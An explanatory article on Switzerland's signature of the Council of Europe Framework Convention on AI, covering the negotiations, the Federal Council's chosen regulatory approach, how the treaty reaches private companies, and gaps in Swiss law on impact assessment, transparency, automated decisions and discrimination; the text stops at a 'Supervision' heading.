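# Switzerland and the Council of Europe AI Convention: signature and ratification

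## The Convention and Switzerland's decision to sign it

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention), whose full title also names human rights, democracy and the rule of law, is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Switzerland signed it on 27 March 2025 but has not ratified it, so it does not yet bind the country. The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, is still having the necessary legislation drafted. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page of the Swiss Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM), which leads on AI policy, the government plans to open the formal consultation in spring 2027. Cantons, parties and interest groups will then be able to comment on a draft before it goes to parliament.

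The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union. Switzerland is not an EU member but has belonged to the Council of Europe since 1963. The organisation's best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights. Each member government decides which of the other treaties to join, and does so in two steps, signature and ratification.

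A state first signs the Convention to endorse the text and signal that it intends to join. When the EU signed, the European Commission stated that the Union "expresses its intention to become a party" (heise online, *EU signs AI convention*), and the European Parliament had yet to give its consent. A state then consents to be bound by ratifying the Convention, which it completes by depositing a document in Strasbourg. Ratification can come long after signature. The EU signed in September 2024, and *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (Council of Europe, 2026) dates its ratification to May 2026.

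Until Switzerland ratifies the AI Convention, its signature has one legal effect. This comes from Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, which Switzerland joined in 1990. A state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. This limited duty does not oblige Switzerland to amend a statute, appoint a supervisor or give anyone a right to complain about an algorithm. It would rule out a step that made the AI Convention pointless for Switzerland before the country had joined, but such a step is hard to picture because the treaty leaves so much to each state.

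### What the Convention contains

Article 2 of the Convention defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The system's goals may be explicit or implicit, and systems differ in their autonomy and in how far they adapt once they are in use. The Convention's German title is *Rahmenübereinkommen des Europarats über künstliche Intelligenz und Menschenrechte, Demokratie und Rechtsstaatlichkeit*. Its definition is practically the same as the one the OECD adopted in November 2023, according to the *Auslegeordnung zur Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025), the Swiss overview of regulatory options by OFCOM (BAKOM in German).

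The definition does not depend on a particular technique, so it covers both a chatbot and a program that scores loan applicants. The Convention's explanatory report lists typical uses, including welfare benefits, recruitment, asylum procedures and policing. *How intelligent are safeguards against AI abuse?*, published by SWI swissinfo.ch, the international service of the Swiss Broadcasting Corporation, quotes this list. The Convention covers activities throughout the life cycle of such systems, from design to decommissioning, where they may interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It applies directly to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each Party (a state, or the EU, for which the Convention is in force) chooses how to deal with the risks.

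Chapter III contains the principles. Each Party must have measures in place:

- to respect human dignity and individual autonomy (Article 7);
- to ensure suitable transparency and oversight, including ways to identify AI-generated content (Article 8);
- to ensure accountability and responsibility for adverse effects (Article 9);
- to ensure equality and non-discrimination (Article 10);
- to protect privacy and personal data (Article 11).

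The obligations that follow are weaker. Article 12 requires Parties to take measures on reliability only "as appropriate", and Article 13 merely calls on them to enable regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised environments for testing new systems. Article 5 sets a separate general obligation on democracy, under which Parties must seek to ensure that nobody uses AI systems to undermine the separation of powers, the independence of the courts or access to justice.

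Most of these articles require parties to "adopt or maintain" measures. This wording matters a good deal for Switzerland, because a state whose existing law already meets a requirement can leave that law unchanged and only has to fill the gaps.

The Convention adds procedural duties to these principles. Parties must ensure that people have an accessible and effective remedy when the use of an AI system violates their human rights, and enough information about the system to contest a decision. Parties must also identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems. If a Party considers a particular use incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, it must examine whether to impose a moratorium or a ban, but the decision is left to that Party.

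The Convention wholly or partly excludes three fields. It does not apply to national defence. A Party need not apply it to activities that protect national security, on the understanding that these activities comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The Convention could therefore cover a hospital that tries out an unfinished diagnostic system on real patients, but probably not a laboratory that trains the same system on a closed data set.

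The Convention is a framework treaty that sets goals and lets each state decide how to meet them. Under Article 1, a Party may give effect to it through "legislative, administrative or other measures", graduated according to the severity and likelihood of harm. Under Article 6, a Party implements the principles in a way that suits its own legal system. The preamble also foresees further agreements on specific questions, and Article 22 allows every Party to protect people more strongly than the Convention requires. The law firm Homburger points out in *Swiss AI regulation* that the Convention prescribes no specific prohibitions and leaves ratifying states to assess whether they need particular rules. The EU's much more detailed AI Act, by contrast, forbids certain applications.

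Critics see this latitude as the Convention's main weakness. SWI swissinfo.ch reported complaints from NGOs that the Convention lacks the legal force to make states comply. Late in the negotiations, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, warned of a "missed opportunity". The critics have a point, because two states could both ratify the Convention and end up with very different levels of protection. But the latitude was deliberate, and Switzerland, for one, had asked for it before the talks began.

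### Negotiations under a Swiss chair

Preparations started in September 2019. The Committee of Ministers, through which member states' governments take the Council of Europe's decisions, set up a two-year ad hoc committee to find out whether a binding instrument on AI was feasible, as the Dutch organisation ALLAI recounts in *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on AI* (2024). A new body, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), took over at the beginning of 2022 and was to draft a binding text by November 2023.

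The Federal Council approved the mandate of the Swiss delegation on 16 September 2022, five days before the negotiations opened, and announced it in *Switzerland's participation in negotiations on artificial intelligence* (2022). According to the release, as carried by the news service IEU Monitoring, Switzerland wanted the new rules to address the negative effects of AI rather than the technology itself. The rules should also foster innovation while guaranteeing human rights, and leave states enough freedom that countries outside the Council of Europe could apply them too. Most of these aims are reflected in the finished Convention.

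Switzerland also supplied the CAI's chair, Thomas Schneider, an ambassador and vice-director of OFCOM, who had held the post since April 2022. His position drew criticism at home during the talks. SWI swissinfo.ch described a fierce struggle behind the scenes over scope and wording, and warned that states outside the Council of Europe which put their AI industry before human rights might win it with Swiss help. The United States, Israel, Canada and Japan could speak in the committee but not vote.

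It is hard to judge from outside how much Schneider's chairmanship shaped the result. The treaty gives Parties a choice over private companies and includes a broad exception for national security. Both provisions suit governments wary of binding rules, which is consistent with the criticism. They are also consistent with wanting a treaty that countries with very different legal systems could join, which is how the Council of Europe justified the choice over companies. Schneider took this second view, telling the news agency Keystone-SDA that the will on all sides to reach an agreement "with global reach" had prevailed in the end. The agency's report appeared in The Swiss Times as *Council of Europe committee draws up AI agreement with “global reach”* (2024).

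The committee finished the text on 14 March 2024, about four months late. The 46 member states, the EU and eleven other states had taken part, including the United States, Japan, Uruguay and the Holy See. Companies, NGOs and academics could comment as observers but could not negotiate, which the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American think tank, called "a bad start". The Committee of Ministers adopted the Convention in Strasbourg on 17 May 2024, at a session attended by the Swiss foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis. OFCOM's *Council of Europe adopts Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) stressed that Switzerland had been active throughout the negotiations.

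### Why Switzerland did not sign in Vilnius

The Council of Europe opened the Convention for signature on 5 September 2024, at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius, Lithuania. According to the Council of Europe, nine states and the European Union signed that day. The states were Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, Israel and the United States. Switzerland did not sign that day, although a Swiss official had chaired the negotiations.

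Switzerland was not among the first signatories because the government was still reviewing AI regulation. The review was examining whether the Convention would form the basis of Swiss AI policy and when Switzerland might sign and ratify it. The communications ministry told SWI swissinfo.ch that it welcomed the first signatures, but the outlet reported that signing was not an option until the ministry had presented its findings. The Federal Council had already signalled its approval of the text in May, so the delay was not a rejection.

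Waiting did not disadvantage Switzerland legally, because the Convention stays open for signature to the other members of the Council of Europe at any time, as a document of the Council of the EU confirms. Signing in Vilnius would also have prejudged a review whose outcome the Federal Council had expressly ordered to be kept open.

### The review and its three approaches

The Federal Council had commissioned this review on 22 November 2023, when neither the Convention nor the AI Act was final. It asked the Federal Department of the Environment, Transport, Energy and Communications (DETEC), to which OFCOM belongs, to identify possible approaches by the end of 2024. These approaches were to build on existing Swiss law and be compatible with both the AI Act and the Convention, according to DETEC's *Federal Council examining regulatory approaches to AI* (2023). The foreign ministry also worked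 on the review.

In 2019 an interdepartmental working group had found the general legal framework sufficient in principle, although it saw considerable need for clarification in some applications. AI then developed quickly, the Council of Europe and the EU produced their rules, and members of parliament and civil society groups called on the government to clarify the law. BAKOM gives these developments as the background to the new review. About 25 federal offices contributed to the review, which compared regulation in 20 countries. For Switzerland, it examined only federal law, not cantonal or communal law.

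OFCOM's overview reached the Federal Council on 12 February 2025. It set out three approaches, each going further than the one before.

1. **Carry on sector by sector.** Federal offices would continue to adapt the law where a particular field required it, for instance in transport or health, and where necessary in cross-cutting areas such as data protection. The Federal Council would propose nothing beyond that. There would be no general rules on AI and no coordinated federal response to problems that cut across sectors.
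2. **Ratify the Convention.** The federal government would coordinate its response to the main risks for fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law, for example through rules on transparency and risk assessment. OFCOM distinguished two variants. In the minimal one, the state would bear more extensive duties than private actors; in the fuller one, the duties of both would be similar.
3. **Ratify the Convention and follow the EU's AI Act.** Switzerland would add risk-based rules for products with AI components, so that its companies would face the same requirements at home as in the EU. That could ease access to the European single market, at the price of dense regulation in Switzerland.

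The case for the third approach rests on trade. Under an agreement, Switzerland and the EU recognise each other's product conformity assessments, and OFCOM considered the agreement's interplay with the AI Act important for Swiss business. But Switzerland could have dealt with this without copying the Act. A Swiss company that offers an AI system in the EU, or whose system produces output that people use there, falls under the Act whatever Switzerland decides, as the law firm CMS explains in *Switzerland to ratify Europe's landmark AI Framework Convention*. Swiss rules modelled on the Act would have placed the same burden on firms that sell only at home.

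The first approach required the least new legislation, but it offered no common answer to problems such as opaque decisions, which arise in banks, hospitals and tax offices alike. It would also have left Switzerland outside a treaty that a Swiss official had guided to completion.

### The decision of 12 February 2025 and the signature

The Federal Council chose the second approach on the day it received the overview. It announced in *AI regulation* (2025) that Switzerland intended to ratify the Convention and make the necessary amendments to Swiss law, while work on rules for individual sectors such as healthcare and transport would continue. The decision had three stated aims: to strengthen Switzerland as a location for innovation, to safeguard fundamental rights, including economic freedom, and to increase public trust in AI. The Swiss constitution protects economic freedom as a fundamental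 right, so a company can invoke it against an AI rule.

Innovation and economic freedom are reasons for few new rules, and public trust is perhaps a reason for more, so these aims do not by themselves lead to the second approach. The Federal Council resolved this tension by proposing sector-specific amendments to the law wherever possible, with general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. It also planned to carry out the Convention partly through non-binding measures, such as voluntary commitments by industry. CMS calls this a middle course and expects the Convention to apply primarily to state actors, which would put the Swiss plan closer to the minimal variant than to the fuller one.

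According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications, the Federal Council gave the justice department the lead on the legislation, with a draft due by the end of 2026. The deadline has since been postponed to spring 2027.

The signature took much less time because the Swiss constitution lets the Federal Council sign treaties on its own authority and requires parliament's approval only before ratification. On 26 March 2025 the Federal Council announced in *Switzerland signs Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that Albert Rösti, the minister in charge of DETEC, would sign the next day. It said that signing reaffirmed Switzerland's commitment to the responsible use of AI in accordance with fundamental rights. Rösti signed on 27 March during an official visit to the Council of Europe in Strasbourg, and the Council of Europe (2025) put the number of signatories at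 fifteen.

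## How the Convention applies to private companies

Switzerland has signed the Convention but has not yet announced how the treaty will apply to private businesses such as banks, insurers and software companies. Article 3(1) leaves much of that decision to each Party.

The Convention binds states and affects companies only through the measures those states take. The Federal Office of Justice (FOJ), which is drafting the binding Swiss legislation, examined this in an earlier legal study, *Rechtliche Basisanalyse im Rahmen der Auslegeordnung zu den Regulierungsansätzen* (2024). Swiss courts apply a treaty provision directly only if its wording is unconditional and clear enough to decide a case. The FOJ concluded that the Convention generally fails this test, because it addresses states and lets them choose how to implement it. A customer therefore could not sue her bank for breaching the Convention;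 she would need to rely on a Swiss statute. The FOJ did not rule out that a court might take a different view in a particular case. If someone complained that Switzerland had failed to act, a court could also find that the legislature had a duty to do so. But where the Convention does not prescribe how, the court would only call on the legislature to act.

### What Article 3(1) requires

Subparagraph (a) covers the AI activities of public authorities and of private actors working on their behalf. Following the Convention's explanatory report, the FOJ includes public procurement and companies that provide public services under contract. The Convention therefore still applies when an authority buys an AI system or hires a contractor to do the work.

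Subparagraph (b) deals with all other private actors. Each Party must address the risks and impacts of these actors' AI systems in a way that conforms with the Convention's object and purpose. It can either apply Chapters II to VI to them, which contain the general obligations, principles, remedies, risk management duties and rules on implementation, or take "other appropriate measures". This wording is a compromise between states that wanted the Convention to include the private sector and states that wanted to leave it out.

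A Party must address the risks from private companies' AI but can choose how, so "opt-in", as the arrangement is sometimes called, is a loose description. For example, if a lender's scoring program turns down applicants from certain neighbourhoods, and with them most members of a minority, a Party must deal with that risk even if it has decided against applying Chapters II to VI to companies. It also may not use its choice to fall below its other international obligations. Within two years of joining, and at regular intervals after that, it must report on what it has done under both subparagraphs to the Conference of the Parties, where the treaty's members meet.

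"Other appropriate measures" can be binding or voluntary. A state could choose this option and still pass a strict statute on AI in insurance, for example. Under the explanatory report, administrative and voluntary measures also qualify.

### The declarations of Norway, Ukraine and the EU

Each Party must declare to the Secretary General of the Council of Europe which option it has chosen. It can make this declaration when it signs, must make it by the time it ratifies, and can change it at any time. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, three of which have made a declaration.

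When Norway signed on 5 September 2024, it declared that it would apply the principles and obligations of Chapters II to VI to the activities of private actors, but it did not name a law to do this. Ukraine, which signed on 15 May 2025, chose to take other appropriate measures instead and did not specify any. Neither country has ratified the Convention.

When the EU ratified the Convention in May 2026, it declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there. It would do this "through the implementation of" the AI Act, and other EU law may also contribute.

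Norway and the EU both chose to apply the Convention to private companies, but the EU tied its choice to the AI Act. According to OFCOM's overview, the Act places no obligations on systems with minimal or no risk and gives individuals few rights of their own. The EU's decision may therefore change little for a company with a low-risk system. The option a state picks is a poor guide to how strict its rules are, and a state that chose other measures could protect people better.

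By 23 October 2026, Switzerland had not yet declared how it would apply the Convention to private companies. The declaration is due only when it ratifies. By then the government should know which statutes parliament has amended, so it can describe actual law, whereas Ukraine could only state an intention.

### What the Federal Council has decided and what it has left open

After deciding in February 2025 to ratify the Convention, the Federal Council ordered a bill with measures in areas including transparency, data protection, non-discrimination and supervision, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications. The Council has not announced how far each measure will apply to companies, or which option Switzerland will declare.

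The FOJ's study went further, but only in its working assumption that the Swiss legislature will also apply the Convention's provisions to the private sector. The study is dated 31 August 2024, more than five months before the decision. If the government followed that assumption, the Swiss declaration would resemble Norway's.

The FOJ reached its assumption by ruling out the alternatives. The explanatory report would allow a Party to deal with companies through administrative measures, which in Switzerland would mean directives or circulars. But rules that impose duties on companies restrict their economic freedom, and restricting a fundamental right generally requires a statute passed by parliament. The FOJ also doubted that purely voluntary measures, without any action by the state, could achieve the Convention's aims. The state could, however, oblige companies to set up self-regulation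 or support them in doing so.

Even on this assumption, companies would not face the same duties as the state. The FOJ wanted the law to distinguish between the two, because Swiss law generally demands more of public authorities. The minimal and fuller variants in OFCOM's overview differ mainly in what they ask of companies:

| Subject | Minimal implementation | Fuller implementation |
|---|---|---|
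| Public register of AI systems | Only systems that the state uses | Possibly private systems too |
| Risk and impact assessment | Public bodies and a limited circle of private actors, in less detail | A wider circle of private actors, in more detail, possibly with confirmation by an authority |
| Discrimination by private actors | No extension of fundamental rights guarantees | Possibly new rights and duties |
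| Supervisory authorities | Power to investigate, but for example none to impose sanctions | Possibly power to issue decisions or sanctions |

These are examples of what the law could contain, and OFCOM left the details to later work. Both versions include some binding rules for companies. OFCOM agreed with the FOJ that self-regulation alone would not be enough.

### Fundamental rights between private parties

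In the minimal version, the Convention would apply to private actors only where fundamental rights take effect between private parties. The same limit appears in the FOJ's study.

Fundamental rights primarily protect people against the state, which lawyers call vertical effect. A right has horizontal effect if it also matters between two private parties, such as an employee and a company. This effect can be direct or indirect.

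When a constitutional right has direct effect between private parties, one party can enforce it against another without relying on any other rule. According to the FOJ, the only right in the Swiss Constitution with this effect is the right of women and men to equal pay.

With indirect effect, a fundamental right affects private parties through ordinary law. Parliament passes a statute that protects the relevant interest, or a court interprets an existing rule in light of the right. Article 35(3) of the Constitution requires the authorities to ensure that fundamental rights, where suitable, also take effect between private parties. Because this duty falls on the authorities, someone who feels wronged by a company usually still has to rely on a statute such as the Civil Code or the Data Protection Act.

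The FOJ considered that the Convention does not extend this effect. The Convention would not apply to a dispute that has no connection with a fundamental right. The FOJ's examples are a robotic mower that cuts only half the lawn and a smart fridge that sets the wrong temperature. The owner may have a warranty claim, but the defect does not violate her human rights.

For most AI systems that worry people, it is hard to tell whether the Convention applies. The Federal Office of Justice conceded that there is no clear-cut answer, because the effect of a right between private parties depends on the right, the interest it protects and the circumstances. The answer can also change over time. Switzerland has joined treaties against discrimination on grounds of race, sex and disability, and the European Court of Human Rights may read further duties to protect people into the European Convention on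 Human Rights. A company would struggle to work out from this doctrine alone whether the AI Convention covers its software. A statute that names the uses and the duties would be more helpful to the company, even if it were stricter.

### Example: a rejected job applicant

Suppose an AI tool sorts applications for an accounting job. It has learned from earlier hiring decisions to mark down foreign-sounding surnames, and it rejects a well-qualified applicant for that reason.

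**If a canton uses the tool**, subparagraph (a) applies. The constitutional ban on discrimination binds the canton directly, whether an official or a program sorted the applications. If an automated decision can seriously interfere with fundamental rights, it also needs a basis in a formal statute. The FOJ points out that the cantons would have to implement the Convention in their own areas of responsibility, and that cantonal law generally governs how cantonal bodies process data. The applicant's position could therefore depend on what her canton does, whatever the federal bill contains.

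**A recruitment firm uses the tool for the canton.** Subparagraph (a) still applies, because the firm is working on the canton's behalf. The business federation economiesuisse notes in its dossier on existing law, *KI in der Schweiz* (2023), that the constitutional ban on discrimination also binds private parties that perform state tasks. Lawyers might argue about whether sorting applications is such a task, but the canton remains bound when it acts on the firm's list.

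If a private employer uses the tool, subparagraph (b) applies, and the constitutional ban does not bind the employer directly. The applicant can try to rely on her personality rights under the Civil Code. According to economiesuisse, legal scholars widely accept that unjustified unequal treatment in concluding a contract can infringe these rights, although the protection is not absolute. If the tool had marked her down for being a woman, she could have relied on the Gender Equality Act, which sets out explicit duties for private employers.

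Article 21 of the Data Protection Act might help a rejected job applicant find out what happened, since it requires companies to inform people about automated individual decisions. But the duty does not cover partly automated decisions, so it may not apply if a recruiter reviewed an AI tool's list and confirmed the rejection. OFCOM suggested extending the duty to partly automated decisions even in the minimal implementation.

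If a private employer's AI tool rejected a job applicant for a discriminatory reason, the case would probably fall within the Convention's reach in Switzerland, because discrimination touches a fundamental right that already has some indirect effect in private law. It would be different if the tool rejected her because it could not open her file, which looks more like an ordinary product fault, such as a faulty fridge. But she would receive the same rejection email in both cases and could not tell them apart without information from the employer. Transparency rules therefore matter even when the right not to suffer discrimination is beyond doubt.

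### Voluntary measures

The Federal Council instructed OFCOM to draw up a plan for the non-binding measures by the end of 2026, together with the FOJ and the foreign and economic affairs departments, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery.

On 10 February 2026 the Digital Switzerland Advisory Board discussed what non-binding measures could look like. The board brings members of the government together with people from politics, business, academia and civil society. Participants discussed voluntary commitments by individual industries, codes of ethics and standards, and in particular ideas for self-regulation from the media and energy industries. The Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026) reports broad support for combining legislation with non-binding measures, on the grounds that legislation usually takes several years and an industry can start on a code much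 sooner. Rösti, who chaired the meeting, called transparency and traceability key to public confidence and said that the protection of fundamental rights must not suffer.

The media industry has already adopted its own AI code, as heise online reported in *Swiss media industry adopts AI code*. OFCOM had earlier cited the Swiss Press Council's guidelines on AI as the kind of initiative the state could support.

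OFCOM published its *Handreichung für einen KI-Kodex*, a guide to drawing up an AI code, on 28 October 2026. According to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung*, it is meant to be a "toolbox" that helps associations and companies set up voluntary measures. The government also plans non-binding industry dialogues, guidelines and industry standards. Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026) describes this as regulation on two levels, with voluntary commitments supplementing the law.

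A code can be a useful supplement to binding rules. A hospital association knows better than parliament what a doctor needs to know about a diagnostic system, and it can revise its advice when the system changes. But the employer in the example could decline to sign a code, and the applicant would then gain nothing from it. Even with the guide, the FOJ and OFCOM still think companies need some binding rules if Switzerland is to meet its obligations.

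### How far should private duties go?

economiesuisse would keep the binding part small. In a statement on the day of the Federal Council's decision, economiesuisse's *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat* (2025), it welcomed the plan to build on existing law and called many Swiss statutes "KI-ready", that is, ready for AI. Parliament should fix specific gaps sector by sector, and industry agreements should do part of the work. The federation rejects an act on the EU model, because detailed rules could slow innovation and put Swiss companies at a disadvantage against competitors in less strict countries. It does want Swiss rules to be compatible with those of the EU, so that no new trade barriers arise.

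In its 2023 dossier, economiesuisse also argues that AI changes too fast for a precise legal definition, so a law aimed at AI as such would need constant revision. It adds that human judgement is not a very high standard to measure AI against, because people also decide opaquely and with prejudices they may not notice. According to economiesuisse, a well-trained system can be less biased or even expose a pattern of unequal treatment in earlier decisions.

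Much of this is sound, and the FOJ agrees that Swiss law already applies in full to AI. But the point about definitions is somewhat weaker now, because the Convention contains a definition broad enough to cover future systems and the FOJ considers a definition in Swiss law desirable too.

The claim that existing law is largely sufficient is weaker. economiesuisse supports it by quoting OFCOM's overview, which calls Switzerland's technology-neutral law a stable foundation in principle. In the next sentence, however, the overview says that adjustments are necessary and that the current framework probably cannot satisfactorily meet the government's three aims for AI regulation. Competition is a fair concern, but it is mainly an argument against copying the AI Act, which the Federal Council has already decided not to do.

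Civil society groups, by contrast, have pressed the government to act. In 2024 AlgorithmWatch, an NGO that examines automated decision-making, published a broad coalition's appeal to the Federal Council under a headline warning that AI can discriminate. OFCOM cited the appeal as one of the growing calls to clarify the law. The government's own findings support the case for binding duties on companies. The constitutional ban on discrimination binds the state, but OFCOM acknowledges that the law covers discrimination by private actors only in fragments. People who suspect discrimination have to bring the claim themselves, often without knowing that a program was involved. The companies most likely to cause harm also have the least reason to sign a voluntary code.

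The main objection to giving companies and the state similar duties is the burden on business. OFCOM expects that such duties could increase this burden, but also protect fundamental rights more comprehensively. The Convention does not require uniform duties, however, and a fiduciary office that uses AI to translate its letters hardly needs an impact assessment.

This objection applies to duties for every company, but much less to duties only for companies that use AI to decide on jobs, loans or insurance. The minimal implementation would allow such duties, because it already provides for impact assessments by a "limited circle" of private actors. Much will depend on whom the draft law includes in that circle.

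## What Swiss law would have to change

Switzerland needs new legislation before it can ratify the Convention. The treaty sets goals and Swiss courts will seldom apply it directly, so people can rely on it only if Swiss statutes put those goals into effect. In its 2024 study, the FOJ compared the Convention with federal law article by article and concluded that existing rules would allow only partial adoption. It considered additions necessary above all to make AI systems more transparent, assess their effects on fundamental rights and supervise them. It also thought AI required some changes to the law whether or not Switzerland ratified.

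To prepare the bill, the FOJ called a working conference for 27 October 2025. Its nine themes were impact assessment, "red lines" (possible bans), democracy, equality and non-discrimination, automated individual decisions, technical standards and codes of conduct, supervision, transparency, and innovation and research. No participant list or summary of the results appears to be public, but the FOJ's factsheets for the conference, *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats* (2025), set out where the office saw gaps and which choices it considered open.

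The FOJ saw no immediate need for new laws to protect democracy. Article 5 of the Convention protects democratic institutions and processes, and Article 34 of the Swiss Constitution already guarantees that voters can form their opinions freely and that the result reflects their will. Courts can annul a vote that fails this standard. The authorities may also have to issue a correction if plainly false information could seriously affect the result. However, Switzerland does not regulate political advertising online, even though it bans it on radio and television.

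### Risk and impact assessment

Article 16 probably requires the largest addition to Swiss law. Each Party must have a framework for identifying, assessing, preventing and mitigating the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the FOJ, this framework must:

- cover a system's whole life cycle, with repeated assessments, because some risks appear only after wide use or a technical change;
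- match the measures to the context, the intended use and the severity or likelihood of harm;
- take account of the views of those involved, such as affected people, outside experts and civil society;
- document the risks, the actual and potential effects, and the way the organisation manages them;
- where appropriate, include testing before first use and after significant changes.

The FOJ regards an impact assessment before a system goes into use as the core of this framework. Article 22 of the Data Protection Act already requires a similar assessment, called a data protection impact assessment, when a company or federal body processes personal data in a way that poses a high risk to people's personality or fundamental rights. The organisation must describe the planned processing, assess the risks and propose protective measures. It judges for itself whether the risk is high, since the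 Act only gives examples, and it can choose its own method.

External oversight of these assessments is limited. If a high risk remains despite the planned measures, the organisation must normally consult the Federal Data Protection and Information Commissioner (FDPIC), who can raise objections and suggest changes. But a company may skip this step if it has consulted its own data protection adviser, and the FOJ reports that companies very rarely consult the FDPIC. Failing to carry out a required assessment does not lead directly to a penalty. Once the FDPIC learns of the case, it can order the organisation to carry out the assessment, under threat of a fine of up to 250,000 francs, and can also suspend or stop the processing.

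The FOJ concluded that this assessment does not satisfy the Convention, partly because it does not cover systems that process no personal data. For example, if the federal customs service used a program to decide which border crossings to check and when, and the program learned only from the number of past seizures at each crossing, Article 22 would not apply. But past seizures depend partly on where officers looked. If officers had searched one crossing more often because many members of a minority use it, the program would send them back there. They would find more, and the next version would learn from those finds. Travellers at that crossing could face more searches than others for no good reason.

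Even when a system does use personal data, the assessment does not necessarily cover all the rights that matter under the Convention. The Data Protection Act protects personality and rights closely linked to data, such as privacy and control over one's own information. It does not directly protect against discrimination, especially in the private sector. An employer whose recruitment tool marks down foreign-sounding surnames might therefore have to assess how the tool handles applicants' files, but not which applicants it rejects.

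The CAI, the committee that drafted the Convention, has developed a method for the broader assessment called HUDERIA. The name combines human rights, democracy, rule of law and impact assessment. The method is not binding, and each state can adapt it freely. HUDERIA has four parts:

1. An analysis of the context identifies the main risks and helps to decide how thorough the rest of the assessment should be.
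2. The organisation involves people whom the system could affect.
3. It assesses possible harms by their gravity, the number of people affected, how far the damage is reversible, and their probability.
4. It draws up a plan to prevent or reduce the harms.

Applying this method to the customs program would lead officials to ask who uses each crossing, a question that a data protection assessment would give them no reason to raise.

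The form of the Swiss assessment is still undecided. The FOJ wants a method that is precise enough to prevent harm but not too cumbersome for practical use, and that doesn't duplicate the data protection assessment. A short initial screening could reconcile these aims. A company that uses AI to plan its delivery routes could stop there, while the customs service would have to continue to a full assessment. An organisation that needed both assessments could combine them in one document. The law would still have to specify who reviews the result, because an organisation could easily write the assessment in its own favour if nobody outside read it.

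### Transparency

Article 8 requires transparency and oversight measures suited to the context and risks, including ways to identify AI-generated content. Article 15 requires that people be told, where the context calls for it, that they are dealing with an AI system and not a human.

Swiss law covers this only in part. The Data Protection Act entitles people to information about the processing of their data and about fully automated decisions. Other rules apply once someone has misused AI. The Criminal Code punishes anyone who uses another person's identity without consent in order to harm them or gain an unlawful advantage. This can include using a deepfake, a realistic but fabricated image or recording. The victim of a manipulated image can also invoke personality rights under the Civil Code. These rules help only after someone has noticed the fake, and they do not create a general duty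 to label AI-generated content. The FOJ listed labelling among the remaining challenges for the free formation of opinion.

Parliament would have to decide who must disclose what, and to whom. A label helps people recognize an artificial video. For a supervisor to understand how a bank's credit program works, the bank would need to keep technical records. A public register would let people see which systems the authorities use. OFCOM's options differed on whether such a register should include private systems.

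The FOJ expected general transparency rules to improve protection in civil liability and criminal cases as well. This seems right, since someone injured by an AI system can hardly prove fault without knowing what the system did.

### Automated decisions and remedies

The rules on automated decisions will matter more as the state automates its work. The Federal Council wants to automate more of the federal administration in the coming years, including the examination of individual cases, according to Netzwoche's *Wie KI die Bundesverwaltung effizienter machen soll* (2026).

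Article 14 of the Convention requires accessible and effective remedies when the use of an AI system violates human rights. Parties must ensure that organisations document relevant information about such systems and pass it on, so that the people affected can contest decisions that a system makes, or that rest largely on its output, before the competent authority. Article 15 also requires effective procedural safeguards where a system significantly affects human rights.

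The Data Protection Act is narrower. The duty to inform people under Article 21 covers only fully automated decisions. The people affected can also state their view and, under Article 25, ask for the logic behind the decision. Only natural persons have these rights, so a small company cannot use them if a program rejects its loan application. They also do not help if a program scores grant applications and an official rejects all those below 40, because the official has formally made the decision, even if she never opens the files. The Convention can cover this case because the decision rests largely on the score.

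People dealing with a federal authority have further protection under administrative law. The authority must establish the facts itself, hear the person concerned and give reasons for its decision. The FOJ points out exceptions, such as when the authority need not hold a prior hearing because the person can lodge an objection afterwards. An objection is only useful if the person understands the reasons for the decision, and officials may struggle to explain a score from a system they do not understand themselves. A private bank, by contrast, has no general duty to give reasons.

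According to the FOJ, legislation appears necessary for partly automated decisions. The office left open whether to extend the duty to inform people, their right to request information, or both. Parliament would also need to define how much influence a system must have before the duties apply. For example, an official who uses AI to correct her spelling should not have to disclose it. The duties should probably apply when the system's output could change the decision, because a test based on who signs the decision would be too easy to avoid.

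### Discrimination by private companies

Article 10 requires Parties to ensure respect for equality and the prohibition of discrimination, as existing international and domestic law defines them. It also commits Parties to measures against inequalities, in line with their human rights obligations. According to the FOJ, the Convention does not create a new right or change the scope of the existing one. But protection must be as effective when AI is involved as when it is not.

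Swiss law has no general ban on discrimination between private parties, only separate rules for particular grounds and areas. These include the Gender Equality Act and the Disability Discrimination Act. The disability act covers federal employees, education and certain services open to the public, and at the end of 2024 the Federal Council proposed extending it to all employment relationships. In other cases, a person may have to rely on personality rights or on the employer's duty of care in the Code of Obligations.

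AI makes this patchwork less effective, although one could argue that the Convention does not affect it because it existed before AI. A system can repeat the same bias across thousands of applications, and its opacity makes it hard to establish which criteria led to a result. A rejected applicant who once had to prove what a manager thought may now have to prove how a model weighed hundreds of variables. If she has much less chance of proving her case, the same right protects her less than before.

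Some people call for a general equal treatment act. The FOJ acknowledges that stronger anti-discrimination law would also help with AI, but treats it as a question of political will. It puts more emphasis on targeted changes, such as stricter transparency duties and an obligation to analyse the risk of discrimination. These would make bias easier to find, but they would not help an applicant much if no rule clearly prohibited the bias they had proved. Parliament would still need to decide whether to fill the gaps in the ban on discrimination.

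### Supervision

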